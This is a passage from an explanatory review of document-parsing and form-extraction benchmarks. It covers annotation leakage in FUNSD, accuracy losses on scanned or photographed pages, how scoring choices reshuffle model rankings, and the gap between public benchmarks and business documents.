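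A better test is to train and evaluate the models with word boxes, so that neither dataset supplies segment boxes. LayoutLMv3 large then scores 83.23 on FUNSD and 83.25 on EC-FUNSD. The difference is 0.7 points for GeoLayoutLM and 1.3 for LayoutLMv3 base. If the new labels had caused most of the drop, a large gap would remain. The gap nearly disappears, so the segment boxes must be the main cause.

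LayoutLMv3's pre-training on segment boxes is probably only part of the reason it does worse with word boxes. Switching to word boxes in both training and testing lowers the three models' scores by only 0.6 to 2.6 points on EC-FUNSD, compared with 8.5 to 9.8 on FUNSD.

GeoLayoutLM's result is harder to interpret than the other two because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues switched off its image input on EC-FUNSD. They did so because the model takes image features from whole blocks, and some entities in EC-FUNSD have no block of their own. Some of its 7.48-point loss could come from the missing image input, though the two versions of LayoutLMv3 kept theirs and lost slightly more.

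The test set has only 50 forms, all from the old tobacco archive, so the scores are limited evidence about other documents. This has little effect on the comparison between FUNSD and EC-FUNSD, since both use the same pages, but a company's forms could have far more or far fewer entities that share a line.

A company could also try to create good groups itself. Mistry and Arzeno (2023) tried this in *Document Understanding for Healthcare Referrals*, using faxed and scanned referrals to radiology centres. Amazon Textract gave them boxes for words and lines, but a ready-made layout tool grouped the lines poorly, so they wrote their own grouping program. LayoutLMv3 still did worst overall with segment boxes alone, partly because a name or date often shared its segment with other words. It did best overall with word boxes. Segment boxes helped with long entities such as addresses, and a model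 trained first on segment boxes and then on word boxes did best on those. Grouping is therefore useful when a system can produce it, but the automatic groups helped much less than FUNSD's perfect ones.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not test generative models, which write out the values instead of tagging words. They argue that layout models are still the main approach in industry and that generative models do worse at extraction, but the comparison they cite is from 2024. GPT-4o has since scored far higher than LayoutLMv3 on VRDU's registration forms. EC-FUNSD shows that published scores for layout models are too high, but not whether a layout model or a generative model would do better on a company's forms.

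### Which systems still depend on boxes?

The leak occurs only if a model uses segment positions and the segments come from people who knew the answers. StructuralLM, LiLT, LayoutLMv3 and LayoutMask all use segment boxes. LayoutLM and LayoutLMv2 were designed for word boxes, but researchers can give them segment boxes too, and Tu and colleagues report that this raises scores in the LayoutLM family by about eight points on FUNSD. Segment boxes may be why LayoutLMv2 scored 88.1 in the template experiment by Laatiri and colleagues, compared with 82.76 in the table above.

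Some generative models also receive coordinates. LMDX is one example, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues mention LayoutLLM and a method that represents each bounding box as a single token. Those coordinates can reveal the answers if they come from FUNSD's annotations, but not if they come from an OCR engine, as they would in production.

A VLM that receives only the page image doesn't get the boxes or word order that could reveal the answer. It has to work out that "SUPPLIED" belongs under "# OF STORES", so its score on FUNSD is not directly comparable with a score of 90 from a layout model that received the annotated blocks.

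*Architecture-Agnostic Curriculum Learning for Document Understanding* (2026) used LayoutLMv3 as a baseline and obtained about 82 on FUNSD instead of the published 90 or so. The paper attributes the difference to cautious training settings. But LayoutLMv3 also scores about 82 without the annotated groups, so the lower score could come from either poor training or a fairer test.

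## How much accuracy is lost when the same page is scanned or photographed?

A model that reads the page image doesn't use annotated boxes, but its accuracy depends on image quality. Comparing its scores on clean PDFs and photographed receipts wouldn't show how much photographing a page lowers accuracy, because the receipts also differ from the PDFs in wording and layout.

Paired capture tests measure how much accuracy a model loses when a page is scanned or photographed. Researchers take a page whose correct transcript they already have, print it or show it on a screen, and then scan or photograph it. Because the text stays the same, they can score the model's output for the original image and for the new one against the same transcript. If the model scores 90 on the original and 78 on the photograph, the loss from photographing the page is 12 points.

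### Three versions of each page

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced PureDocBench, a paired test of document parsing with 1,475 synthetic pages from ten fields, including finance, medicine and logistics. Language models wrote the pages in HTML, the code behind web pages, and a browser turned them into images. The researchers discarded pages with broken layouts or repetitive content. They took the reference transcripts from the same HTML and checked them with software and by hand. Because the pages are newly written, they are less likely than public ones to be in a model's training data.

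Each page has three versions:

- The clean version is the image from the browser.
- For the simulated version, software adds one of ten kinds of moderate damage, such as yellowed paper, fax marks, heavy compression or a distorted perspective.
- The real capture is a phone photograph of a printout, a photocopy or a screen, or a screenshot with social-media compression.

The score is the same kind of average as in OmniDocBench, covering text, formulas and tables. The 58 models tested average 68.8 on the clean pages. They lose 3.34 points on the simulated versions and 11.61 on the real captures, so a company that relied on this simulation would expect less than a third of the real loss. The table shows the six models that scored best on the clean pages.

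| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Real capture | Loss from real capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 | 18.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 | 8.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 | 7.72 |
| OvisOCR2 | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 | 15.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.45 | 78.86 | 73.59 | 6.86 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 | 4.24 |

TeleOCR, a small model built for document parsing, leads on clean pages, GLM-5.3-Flash on simulated damage, and Gemini 3.6 Flash on real captures. Between the clean pages and the real captures, Gemini rises from sixth place to first, TeleOCR drops from first to eighth, and ten of the 15 pairs among these six models switch order. The top three on real captures are within 0.8 points of each other, so their order is uncertain, but all three are at least 5.9 points ahead of TeleOCR. A buyer who tested only on simulated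 damage would have missed TeleOCR's drop, because it still comes second there.

Two models don't fit the general pattern. Claude Opus 5 loses more on simulated damage than on real captures, and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 1.94 points higher on real captures than on clean pages. A photograph can't contain more of the text than the original image, so something other than legibility must affect scores by about two points. Small differences between versions of a page are therefore weak evidence about a single model.

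Some individual errors would be serious in a business. MinerU2.5-Pro read a menu correctly from the clean image but left out "Hazelnut" when it read a photograph of the creased page. In a compressed screenshot, the model misread a subscription price of $99 to $499 a month as $39 to $99.

### Why specialised parsers lose more

PureDocBench divides the models into three types. Multi-stage parsers find the regions of a page, such as paragraphs and tables, and then read each one. End-to-end parsers are also built for documents but convert the whole page at once. General VLMs can do many tasks besides reading documents.

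| Type | Models | Mean score on clean pages | Loss from simulated damage | Loss from real capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage parsers | 13 | 67.3 | 5.17 | 14.23 |
| End-to-end parsers | 19 | 68.9 | 4.14 | 12.99 |
| General VLMs | 26 | 69.6 | 1.84 | 9.30 |

The three types start from similar scores on clean pages, so the general models don't lose less simply because they had less to lose.

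Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *DocPTBench* that multi-stage parsers lose accuracy because they often assume that every region is a rectangle with level sides, which is not true of a tilted or curved page. A line of text that is 2,000 pixels long and slopes by three degrees ends about 105 pixels higher or lower than it starts, or about two lines if the lines are 50 pixels apart. A rectangle that contains a whole sloping paragraph will therefore include text from its neighbours, while a tighter one will cut off some words. Even perfect character recognition in the second stage can't correct these errors.

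DocPTBench uses the 981 pages of the original OmniDocBench. Du and colleagues made a simulated photograph of every page and took real photographs of 100 pages under four conditions, for a total of 1,381 images. They then ran all the images through a commercial service that flattens photographed pages. If bent and tilted text is the main problem, flattening should remove most of the error that photographing adds.

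The table shows results for the English pages. The error is the average normalised edit distance for text, formulas, tables and reading order, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| Model | Type | Original | Photographed | Flattened | Share of added error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonkeyOCR | Multi-stage | 14.6 | 46.4 | 18.8 | 87% |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Multi-stage | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 | 80% |
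| DeepSeek-OCR | End-to-end | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 79% |
| olmOCR2 | End-to-end | 16.1 | 27.8 | 17.5 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 38% |

MonkeyOCR's error more than triples on the photographed pages, from 14.6 to 46.4, and flattening removes most of the increase. So the shape of the page seems to matter more than blur or poor light, at least for the specialised parsers. The flattening service may also have cropped and sharpened the images, which could explain some of the recovery. On Chinese pages, flattening removes only 68% of MonkeyOCR's added error, perhaps because blur does more harm to characters with many small strokes.

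Rectangular regions can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-OCR reads the page in one go and its error rises even more than MonkeyOCR's. In PureDocBench too, the end-to-end parsers lose almost as much as the multi-stage ones. Training data may matter more than the number of stages. Du and colleagues suggest that general models have learned from more varied and noisier images, but neither study trained the same model with and without such images. Some general models also do badly, and the error of Kimi-VL, a general VLM, rises from 36.5 to 69.6.

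A company that owns a specialised parser could therefore try flattening photographs before replacing the parser. Flattening can help much less with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the photographs added only 3.4 points of error.

### Tilted pages cause the largest losses

To find out which conditions do the most damage, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, captured each of the 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench version 1.5 in five ways, which gave 6,775 images. They printed the pages at high resolution and used a scanner and phones from Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO. Every condition has five variants:

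- Scans include slanted, stapled and low-quality ones as well as good ones.
- Warped pages have folds, crumples, bent corners or the curve of a rolled sheet or an open book.
- Screen photographs show the page on monitors, a laptop, a tablet or a phone.
- Lighting problems include shadows, flash and a colour cast.
- Tilted photographs come from a camera held at various angles, some of them extreme.

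The table shows the overall score, where higher is better, for five of the 20 systems and the mean of all 20.

| System | Scan | Lighting | Screen | Warped | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 66.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.5 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
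| PP-StructureV3 | 84.7 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 38.0 |
| Mean of 20 systems | 87.9 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 76.1 |

Tilt is the worst condition for 14 of the 20 systems, and warping is the second worst on average. This is consistent with DocPTBench, where scores recover after flattening, since tilt and warping both change the shape of the text. Bad lighting lowers scores by less than three points on average compared with a scan.

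The accuracy lost when a page is tilted varies widely between systems. Average scores are lower on tilted pages than on scans by 2.1 points for the six general VLMs, 12.2 for the twelve specialised VLMs, and 37.9 for the two older pipeline tools, Marker and PP-StructureV3. DeepSeek-OCR 2 and Gemini 3 Pro score almost the same on scans, but Gemini scores 28 points higher on tilted pages. The choice between them would hardly matter to an office with a flatbed scanner, but Gemini would be much the better choice for a company whose drivers photograph delivery notes.

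Cui and colleagues did not report results for the clean pages, so these differences are relative to a scan and exclude any accuracy lost in scanning. The researchers also work mainly at Baidu, which makes the winning PaddleOCR-VL-1.6. A later table in the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) ranks Xiaomi's own model first, with an overall score of 95.24 against 93.19 for Baidu's. A buyer should treat such rankings with some caution. The effect of tilt is easier to trust because it comes from comparing each system with itself.

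Both winners are multi-stage systems, which is further evidence that finding regions first can work on photographs. Cui and colleagues credit PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's stability partly to training images with varied lighting.

### Answering questions about photographed pages

The three tests so far concern the transcript of a whole page. In *WildDoc*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still find single answers on a photographed page. They printed documents from DocVQA and from two benchmarks of charts and tables, then photographed each one four times under different conditions, producing more than 12,000 photographs. They reused the original questions and answers.

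The table shows scores on the DocVQA questions, with partial credit for answers that are nearly right. The last column gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly from all four photographs.

| Model | Original scans | Photographs | Correct on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 96.9 | 77.3 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 | 80.3 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 54.3 | 25.9 |
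| InternVL2.5-78B | 95.4 | 69.5 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 | 81.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 63.2 | 39.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL2.5-78B are tied on the original scans but 15.2 points apart on the photographs. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks sixth of the 20 models on the scans but first on the photographs. When the leading models all score above 90 on clean images, the differences between those scores are evidently a poor guide to their accuracy on photographs.

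On a sample of 1,000 questions, people answered 97.2% correctly from the photographs and 98.1% from the scans, so illegible text can explain very little of the models' loss of accuracy.

Taking a second photograph might help correct some of the wrong answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on all four photographs for 68.6% of the questions. Its average score was 81.0, so, ignoring partial credit, it was right on about two in five photographs for the remaining questions. A system that compared the answers from two photographs and sent disagreements to a person would catch some of these errors, but not those where the model made the same mistake twice.

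The type of document also affects the loss. GPT-4o's score drops by 28.3 points on the DocVQA questions and 21.3 on the tables, but by 56.4 on the charts, from 86.7 to 30.3. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures are out of date. Gemini 3.6 Flash's small loss on PureDocBench suggests that current models can do much better, though PureDocBench scores transcripts rather than answers to questions. WildDoc has no separate results for creases, shadows or camera angles.

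### How much is due to the page and how much to the camera?

Photographs in production often show different kinds of documents from those in a benchmark, so a model may face unfamiliar pages and poor images at the same time. TeleOCR's results help separate the two problems. According to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, TeleOCR scores 96.87 on OmniDocBench version 1.6. It scores 87.16 on PureDocBench's clean pages and 69.08 on that benchmark's real captures, a difference of 18.08 points.

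| Comparison | Drop in points | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench 1.6 to PureDocBench, clean | 9.71 | The pages, and possibly the scoring |
| PureDocBench, clean to real capture | 18.08 | Only the capture |

The first drop is hard to interpret because the scoring may not be the same. A scoring program has to match each part of the output to part of the transcript before it can count errors. If a parser returns one paragraph where the transcript has two, a program with rigid matching may count an error even though every character is correct. Version 1.6 of OmniDocBench adapts the matching to reduce this problem. PureDocBench uses the OmniDocBench framework published in 2025 and version 1.5 for comparison, so it may lack the newer matching. Some of the 9.71-point drop could come from the scoring rather than from harder or less familiar pages.

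The second drop doesn't have this problem, because the pages, transcripts and scoring are all the same. Even if the new pages caused the entire first drop, photographing them would still lower TeleOCR's score by almost twice as much.

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 seems to lose more accuracy from the change to new pages than from real capture. It scores 96.33 on OmniDocBench 1.6 but only 64.46 on PureDocBench's clean pages, a drop of almost 32 points. Its score falls another 10.22 points under real capture. Differences in scoring would have to account for more than 21 of the 32 points for the camera to be the larger cause. The same model scores 93.19 on the recaptured pages of OmniDocBench, so a good result on photographs of one collection is weak evidence of a good result on photographs of another.

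TeleOCR scores 88.53 on Wild-OmniDocBench, a set of documents recaptured with glare, blur and distorted perspective. That is slightly higher than its score on PureDocBench's clean pages, though the two benchmarks may be scored differently. A company that receives photographs of unusual forms needs to test on photographs of those forms.

### Staged photographs and real ones

These tests measure the effect of capture well, but their photographs are not production data. The people taking them followed instructions, and in two of the projects they had to retake bad photographs. Cui and colleagues replaced images that were too blurred to read or had lost part of the page, and turned sideways pages upright. Wang, Tang and colleagues rejected any photograph from which a person couldn't answer the questions. Both benchmarks would therefore exclude a customer's blurred photograph of half an invoice.

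PureDocBench includes 83 real captures, 5.6% of its 1,475, that two reviewers found too unclear to check against the transcript. Removing them raises the real-capture scores of 51 models by 2.32 points on average, and no model moves more than two places in the ranking. TeleOCR's loss falls from 18.08 to about 15.6 points, but this figure is inexact because the clean average still includes the pages whose captures the reviewers removed.

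Most of the unreadable images show long pages, which are unusually common in PureDocBench. About a third of its pages are more than twice as tall as they are wide, while A4 is 1.4 times as tall. When a phone camera fits a long page into one picture, the letters become very small. The average loss of 11.61 points may therefore be too high for ordinary invoices, although it could be about right for long till receipts. The generated pages also contain little handwriting, and most are in Chinese or English.

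Real5-OmniDocBench's mix of conditions is also artificial. Each of the five conditions supplies a fifth of the images, so the overall score gives tilted photographs the same weight as scans. A company that knows how common each condition is among its own documents can weight the five scores to match. With 90% scans and 10% tilted photographs, MinerU2.5-Pro would average about 91.0, compared with 86.7 if the two were equally common.

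Simulated damage is cheaper to produce than photographs, but researchers choose how strong it is. PureDocBench's moderate setting reduces accuracy much less than real capture does, while DocPTBench, where 71% of the altered images are simulated, shows very large losses for some models. A company that uses simulated damage should first compare it with some real photographs of the same pages. Otherwise it can't tell whether a small loss means the model is robust or the simulation is too mild.

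## Do rankings hold when the page types or the scoring rules change?

A ranking can change even if every image stays the same, because it depends on the mix of pages and on the program that compares each output with a reference. In RankShift, Afolabi and Lee measured both effects. They ran 16 models on the 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench version 1.5 and scored the outputs with the newer scoring program from version 1.6. Twelve of the models are specialised VLMs, three are general VLMs (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash), and one, Docling, is a pipeline tool. Afolabi and Lee then changed one part of the test at a time and compared the rankings.

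| What changes | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Digital pages or scans of the same pages | 0.80 |
| Formula for the score (mean of 3 comparisons) | 0.78 |
| Format of the reference, comparing whole pages | 0.77 |
| Column layout (mean of 10 comparisons) | 0.49 |
| Page type (mean of 36 comparisons) | 0.48 |
| Format of the reference, comparing piece by piece (mean of 4 comparisons) | 0.33 |

A tau of 0.80 means that 12 of the 120 pairs of models switch order, and a tau of 0.33 means that about 40 do. All these rankings use the text score alone, so rankings by OmniDocBench's combined score could be more or less stable.

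### How a correct page can get a bad score

OmniDocBench's program cuts the parser's output at every blank line and matches the resulting pieces to pieces of the reference.

Suppose the reference lists five delivery terms as separate pieces of 20 characters each. A parser reads every character correctly but returns the terms as one paragraph, separated by spaces, for 104 characters in all. If each piece can have only one match, the scoring program pairs the paragraph with one of the five terms. Turning the paragraph into that term means deleting 84 of the 104 characters, so the distance is 0.81 and the score, which is 1 minus the distance, is 0.19. The other four terms have no match and score 0, so the average is 0.04.

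If the program instead joins all the reference pieces into one string and compares it with the whole output, only the four separators differ, so the score is 1 - 4/104 = 0.96.

Afolabi and Lee tested three ways of matching:

- One-to-one matching works as in the first calculation.
- Flexible matching can merge or split neighbouring pieces of the output to fit the reference. This is the method that the maintainers of OmniDocBench redesigned for version 1.6.
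- Whole-page comparison treats the page as a single string, as in the second calculation.

Whole-page comparison has a drawback too. If a parser returns two columns in the wrong order, the distance is large even though every word is right.

### Two formats of the same reference

OmniDocBench provides its reference in two formats. The default is JSON, which lists every annotated block with its category, and the text score ignores eleven of these categories. The other is a Markdown version of the same annotations, which merges, omits or rewrites some of the blocks.

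The two formats produce similar rankings with whole-page comparison (tau 0.77), but the agreement drops to 0.40 with flexible matching and 0.30 with one-to-one matching. The 0.40 already includes the version 1.6 redesign, so the redesign hasn't solved the problem.

Combining three ways of matching with two reference formats gives six rankings. Four of them agree fairly well with each other (taus from 0.58 to 0.82). The other two, which match pieces to the JSON reference as OmniDocBench normally does, agree with each other (0.77) but less with the first four (0.23 to 0.58). This doesn't show that the usual ranking is wrong, because three of the first four rankings share the Markdown reference and would be expected to agree.

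The table shows how much this choice can affect a model's rank. It gives the ranks of two specialised models, GLM-OCR and RolmOCR, among the 16 models. Each model's outputs are the same in every row.

| Reference and matching | GLM-OCR | RolmOCR |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, flexible | 2nd | 14th |
| Markdown, whole page | 10th | 3rd |
| Markdown, one-to-one | 13th | 5th |

Afolabi and Lee suggest that GLM-OCR adds much more formatting code to its output, which hardly lowers its score when the output is matched against JSON, and that RolmOCR may break the text in different places than the annotators did. Different breaks can't fully explain the rankings, because GLM-OCR also ranks higher when the program compares whole pages with the JSON reference. Which ranking is more useful depends on how the text will be used. Extra formatting code does no harm if the next program removes it, but it would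 clutter a database that stores the text unchanged.

Matching against JSON also seems lenient about text that isn't on the page. Afolabi and Lee sorted 20,610 results, each for one model on one page, by their pattern of scores. In about 12%, the JSON scores were high and the Markdown scores lower, a pattern their manual review linked to extra content such as invented or repeated passages. Another 13% showed a similar pattern linked to formatting code. Only about 0.8% clearly favoured the Markdown reference. These shares are rough because the researchers did not check their explanations against a separate set of labelled pages. Still, a company that worries about invented text has reason not to rely on the JSON score alone.

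The tau values are uncertain because there are only 16 models. For one-to-one matching, tau is 0.30, with a 95% interval from -0.21 to 0.74 that shows how much the result could change with a different set of models. Drawing a different sample of pages matters much less. With one-to-one matching, 35% of the model pairs switch order, with an interval from 27.5% to 36.7% across page samples. In the whole-page comparison, 10% switch, with an interval from 5.8% to 15.8%. The difference between the two comparisons is therefore well established for these 16 models, but another 16 might be more or less sensitive to the format.

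### Academic papers, research reports and certificates

OmniDocBench 1.5 has nine page types, and the ranking of models on one type is often a poor guide to their ranking on another. Rankings on slides and magazines are the most similar, with a tau of 0.72. Rankings on academic papers and research reports are the least similar, with a tau of 0.07, even though both types are mostly dense text. Between those two, 56 of the 120 pairs of models switch order. The model dots.ocr ranks first overall but tenth on academic papers. Between one and four of the top five models differ from one page type to another, depending on the two types compared.

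Column layout has a similar effect. Dolphin 1.5 ranks eleventh overall but fourth on three-column pages. There are only 52 such pages, so much of that difference could be due to chance.

Chance also affects the comparison of page types, which average about 150 pages each. Even two random samples of academic papers would not rank the models identically. Afolabi and Lee don't report how well such samples agree, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 0.48 is due to page type. The nine types also don't include invoices or forms.

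PureDocBench includes documents closer to the ones a business handles. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports scores for 53 models in ten fields, averaged over the clean, simulated and photographed versions of each page. The mean score is 82.9 on academic pages and 42.0 on certificates. GLM-5.3-Flash leads in five fields (academic, education, legal and government, business, and medical) and TeleOCR leads in two (finance and technical documents). Gemini 3.6 Flash leads in publishing, DotsMOCR in logistics, and FD-RL in certificates.

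The table shows five of the models. The last column is recalculated from the published results, using only the text and table scores.

| Model | Academic | Logistics | Certificates | Certificates without formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 92.4 | 62.3 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.2 | 65.0 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| OvisOCR2 | 90.8 | 64.0 | 54.7 | 67.9 |
| FD-RL | 90.6 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 64.6 |
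| TeleOCR | 90.3 | 64.9 | 45.1 | 55.1 |

The five models are within about two points of each other on academic pages but up to almost 24 points apart on certificates. Most of that spread comes from formulas, which make up a third of the score in every field. Formula scores on the 104 certificates are erratic, probably because the pages contain very few formulas. Kimi K2.6 gets 75.7 for formulas on the clean certificates and 0 on the simulated versions of the same pages. FD-RL gets 77.5 on all three versions, while Gemini 3.6 Flash gets no more than 7 on any of them.

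Without formulas, FD-RL goes from leading Gemini by almost 23 points to trailing it by about one, and OvisOCR2 takes first place. A company that processes certificates would probably care more about names and dates than about a few formulas, so it should look at the separate scores before choosing FD-RL. The formulas also partly explain the low mean of 42.0, although FD-RL's table score drops from 76.8 on clean certificates to 31.2 on photographed ones.

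### Why a scan preserves the order and a tilted photograph doesn't

Scanning the pages changes the ranking much less than changing the page type does. In Afolabi and Lee's comparison, 11 of the 16 models move by at most one place. The main exception is dots.ocr, which drops from first to sixth.

A ranking holds when every model's score drops by about the same amount, or when the scores are so far apart that unequal drops don't change the order. A good scan keeps the lines straight and lowers most models' scores only a little. In the capture tests, tilted photographs lowered some models' scores far more than others'.

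The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* lists the scores of 30 systems on recaptured OmniDocBench pages. The tau calculated from these scores is about 0.82 between scans and badly lit photographs, but only about 0.59 between scans and tilted photographs. Both values are based on combined scores for text, tables and formulas, so they are not directly comparable with Afolabi and Lee's 0.80, but they suggest that 0.80 applies to offices with a scanner and is too high for companies that receive photographs taken at an angle.

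The text score formula also has a fairly small effect on the rankings. Afolabi and Lee compared edit distance with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that the output shares with the reference, and METEOR, which matches individual words and considers their order. The taus range from 0.70 to 0.87. First place still changes, from dots.ocr under edit distance to Youtu-Parsing under BLEU and METEOR.

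### A perfect layout with an F1 of 1

Matching causes the same kind of problem when a benchmark scores boxes instead of text. Many parsers first find the regions of a page, and benchmarks often score this step by comparing the predicted boxes with annotated ones. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box typically counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.5.

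If the annotators drew one box around a printed line of ten equally wide words and the model draws one around each word, every predicted box covers about a tenth of the annotated one. The IoU of each is about 0.1, so none counts as correct, although together they contain the whole line.

In *MOTe error*, Bourne, Simbeye and Govia (2026) tested this on 450 generated pages where they knew the position of every character. They used the correct boxes at one granularity as the predictions and the correct boxes at another as the reference. No text was missing or out of place, so an ideal measure would have given 100 every time. The F1 was 1 for word boxes compared with line boxes, and 7 for line boxes compared with paragraph boxes.

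This also happens with real models. On a nineteenth-century newspaper whose annotations mark single lines, the layout models Heron and DocLayout-YOLO had F1 scores of 6 and 4. They missed only 5% of the annotated area, but their boxes were closer to whole paragraphs than to single lines.

F1 can also be far too high, not only far too low. A box that covers just over half of a paragraph passes the 0.5 threshold and counts as fully correct, even though the rest of the text is lost.

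Bourne and colleagues propose a different measure, MOTe, which adds up the annotated area that is missing, covered twice or mixed with unrelated text. In 86% of comparisons on the generated pages, MOTe ranked the model that would cause fewer character errors higher, compared with 68% for F1. The researchers were testing their own measure and assumed perfect character recognition, so its advantage might be smaller in a real system. MOTe also depends partly on granularity. It gives perfect line boxes an error of 0.24 when the reference uses paragraphs, because it counts the white space between the lines as missing.

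The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) also rejects one-to-one matching of boxes. It merges all boxes of one category, such as tables, into a single region before measuring overlap, so the number of boxes doesn't affect the result.

### Pass/fail tests

Another way to avoid the matching problem is to test specific properties of the output. olmOCR-Bench does this with 7,010 pass/fail tests on 1,403 pages. Each test checks one property, such as whether a certain phrase appears, whether one passage comes before another, or whether a table cell is next to the right neighbour. For an invoice, a test could require 1,250.00 to be in the same row as "Total". A parser would pass whether it returned the page as one paragraph or five, and a failure would show what went wrong.

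The disadvantage of scoring by tests is that errors outside them don't affect the score. There are only about five tests per page, so a parser could misread a delivery address or invent a sentence and still pass them all. Edit distance would count those errors, but it counts every other difference too, including many that don't matter to the user.

The choice of tests can also make the benchmark easier than the pages it covers. A language model helped write the tests, and Afolabi and Lee point out that it could only write them about text it could read. A faded fax that the model read poorly would produce fewer and easier tests than a clean page. The score would then be a poor measure of performance on the documents that cause the most trouble in production. Human reviewers can remove bad tests, but the missing ones are only added if the reviewers write them.

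The two kinds of benchmark rank models quite differently. The table shows all seven models for which the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* gives scores on both OmniDocBench 1.6 and olmOCR-Bench. The last column is for ParseBench, another benchmark made up of specific checks.

| Model | OmniDocBench 1.6 | olmOCR-Bench | ParseBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR | 95.15 | 75.2 | 29.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 94.87 | 78.5 | 66.0 |
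| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 93.95 | 87.6 | 74.3 |
| MinerU2.5 | 92.98 | 75.2 | 45.9 |
| Infinity-Parser2-Flash | 91.98 | 86.0 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 90.17 | 76.3 | 41.2 |
| Hunyuan-OCR | 89.87 | 74.7 | not given |

Tau between the first two columns is 0.19. Four models score within two points of each other on olmOCR-Bench, where the margins of error are about one point, so their order there is uncertain. The clearest changes in rank involve the two Infinity-Parser2 models, which the report's own team built.

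The team attributes GLM-OCR's low score on ParseBench to a real difference in ability, not to the scoring. That is plausible, since ParseBench also tests reading charts and locating text, which GLM-OCR doesn't handle. The explanation is weaker for olmOCR-Bench, which tests text, formulas, tables and reading order, much as OmniDocBench does. Those two benchmarks differ in both their pages and their scoring, and in RankShift GLM-OCR fell from 2nd to 13th when only the scoring changed. Running pass/fail tests on OmniDocBench's pages would help separate the two causes.

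### What half a point means at the top of OmniDocBench

The four best models in the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* are within 0.54 points of each other on OmniDocBench 1.6. Higher is better for every score except text, where lower is better.

| Model | Overall | Text, edit distance | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 96.87 | 0.027 | 96.36 | 97.05 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 96.83 | 0.031 | 98.50 | 95.11 |
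| OvisOCR2 | 96.58 | 0.025 | 97.53 | 94.76 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.33 | 0.033 | 97.49 | 94.76 |

OvisOCR2 is best on text, Xiaomi-OCR-0 on formulas and TeleOCR on tables. The overall order depends on giving each category a third of the weight. An accounts department whose invoices have tables but no formulas could ignore the formula scores, and TeleOCR would then lead by about one point instead of 0.04 points.

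The 0.04 gap is also smaller than the differences between published scores for the same model. Six models have version 1.6 scores in both the Xiaomi and Infinity-Parser2 reports, and each model's two scores differ by 0.06 to 0.27 points. GLM-OCR, for instance, has 95.22 in one report and 95.15 in the other.

Errors in the reference matter more as scores approach 100. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows examples of missing words, invented text and wrong table structures in version 1.5, but doesn't estimate how common they are. If such errors remain in version 1.6, a model loses points for reading those pages correctly.

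Some developers also train their models on the scoring rule. Xiaomi's team calculated its model's training rewards using the flexible matching from version 1.6 and the same measures for text, tables and formulas. This may well improve the model's reading, but it can also teach the model to format its output the way the scoring program expects. Part of a small lead could therefore come from a better fit to that program.

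Afolabi and Lee did not test these four models, so nobody knows how their order would change with the Markdown reference. But in RankShift, models moved several places after changes at least as reasonable as the default, so a half-point lead is not a good reason to choose one of the four over another.

Models with similar scores on one benchmark may not be equally good on other documents. The gap between TeleOCR and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, for example, goes from half a point to almost 23 points on PureDocBench's clean pages.

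## What do tests on business documents show?

The most direct evidence would come from running the same models on public benchmarks and on the documents a company receives, as Google's researchers did in 2023. Tata describes the models, which included FormNet and LayoutLMv2, as much less accurate in real use. The benchmarks were FUNSD, CORD and SROIE, and much of the research on extraction depends on them. In the literature review *Deep Learning based Key Information Extraction from Business Documents* (2024), at least a third of the papers use each benchmark, and the average F1 scores are 83 on FUNSD, 94 on CORD and 95 on SROIE.

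Google published no figures for its own documents in either Tata's article or the VRDU paper, so "much less accurate" could mean a loss of 10 points or 40. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the best model on CORD was also the best on Google's documents.

### Few companies publish such comparisons

Published comparisons of this kind are rare, partly because, as Wang and colleagues note, companies can use sensitive documents only internally. Even *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of bank cheques and insurance applications, used synthetic data and no customer documents.

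Google released VRDU as a public substitute. The table compares published F1 scores on CORD and FUNSD with scores on VRDU's two kinds of form, using 200 training documents and familiar templates.

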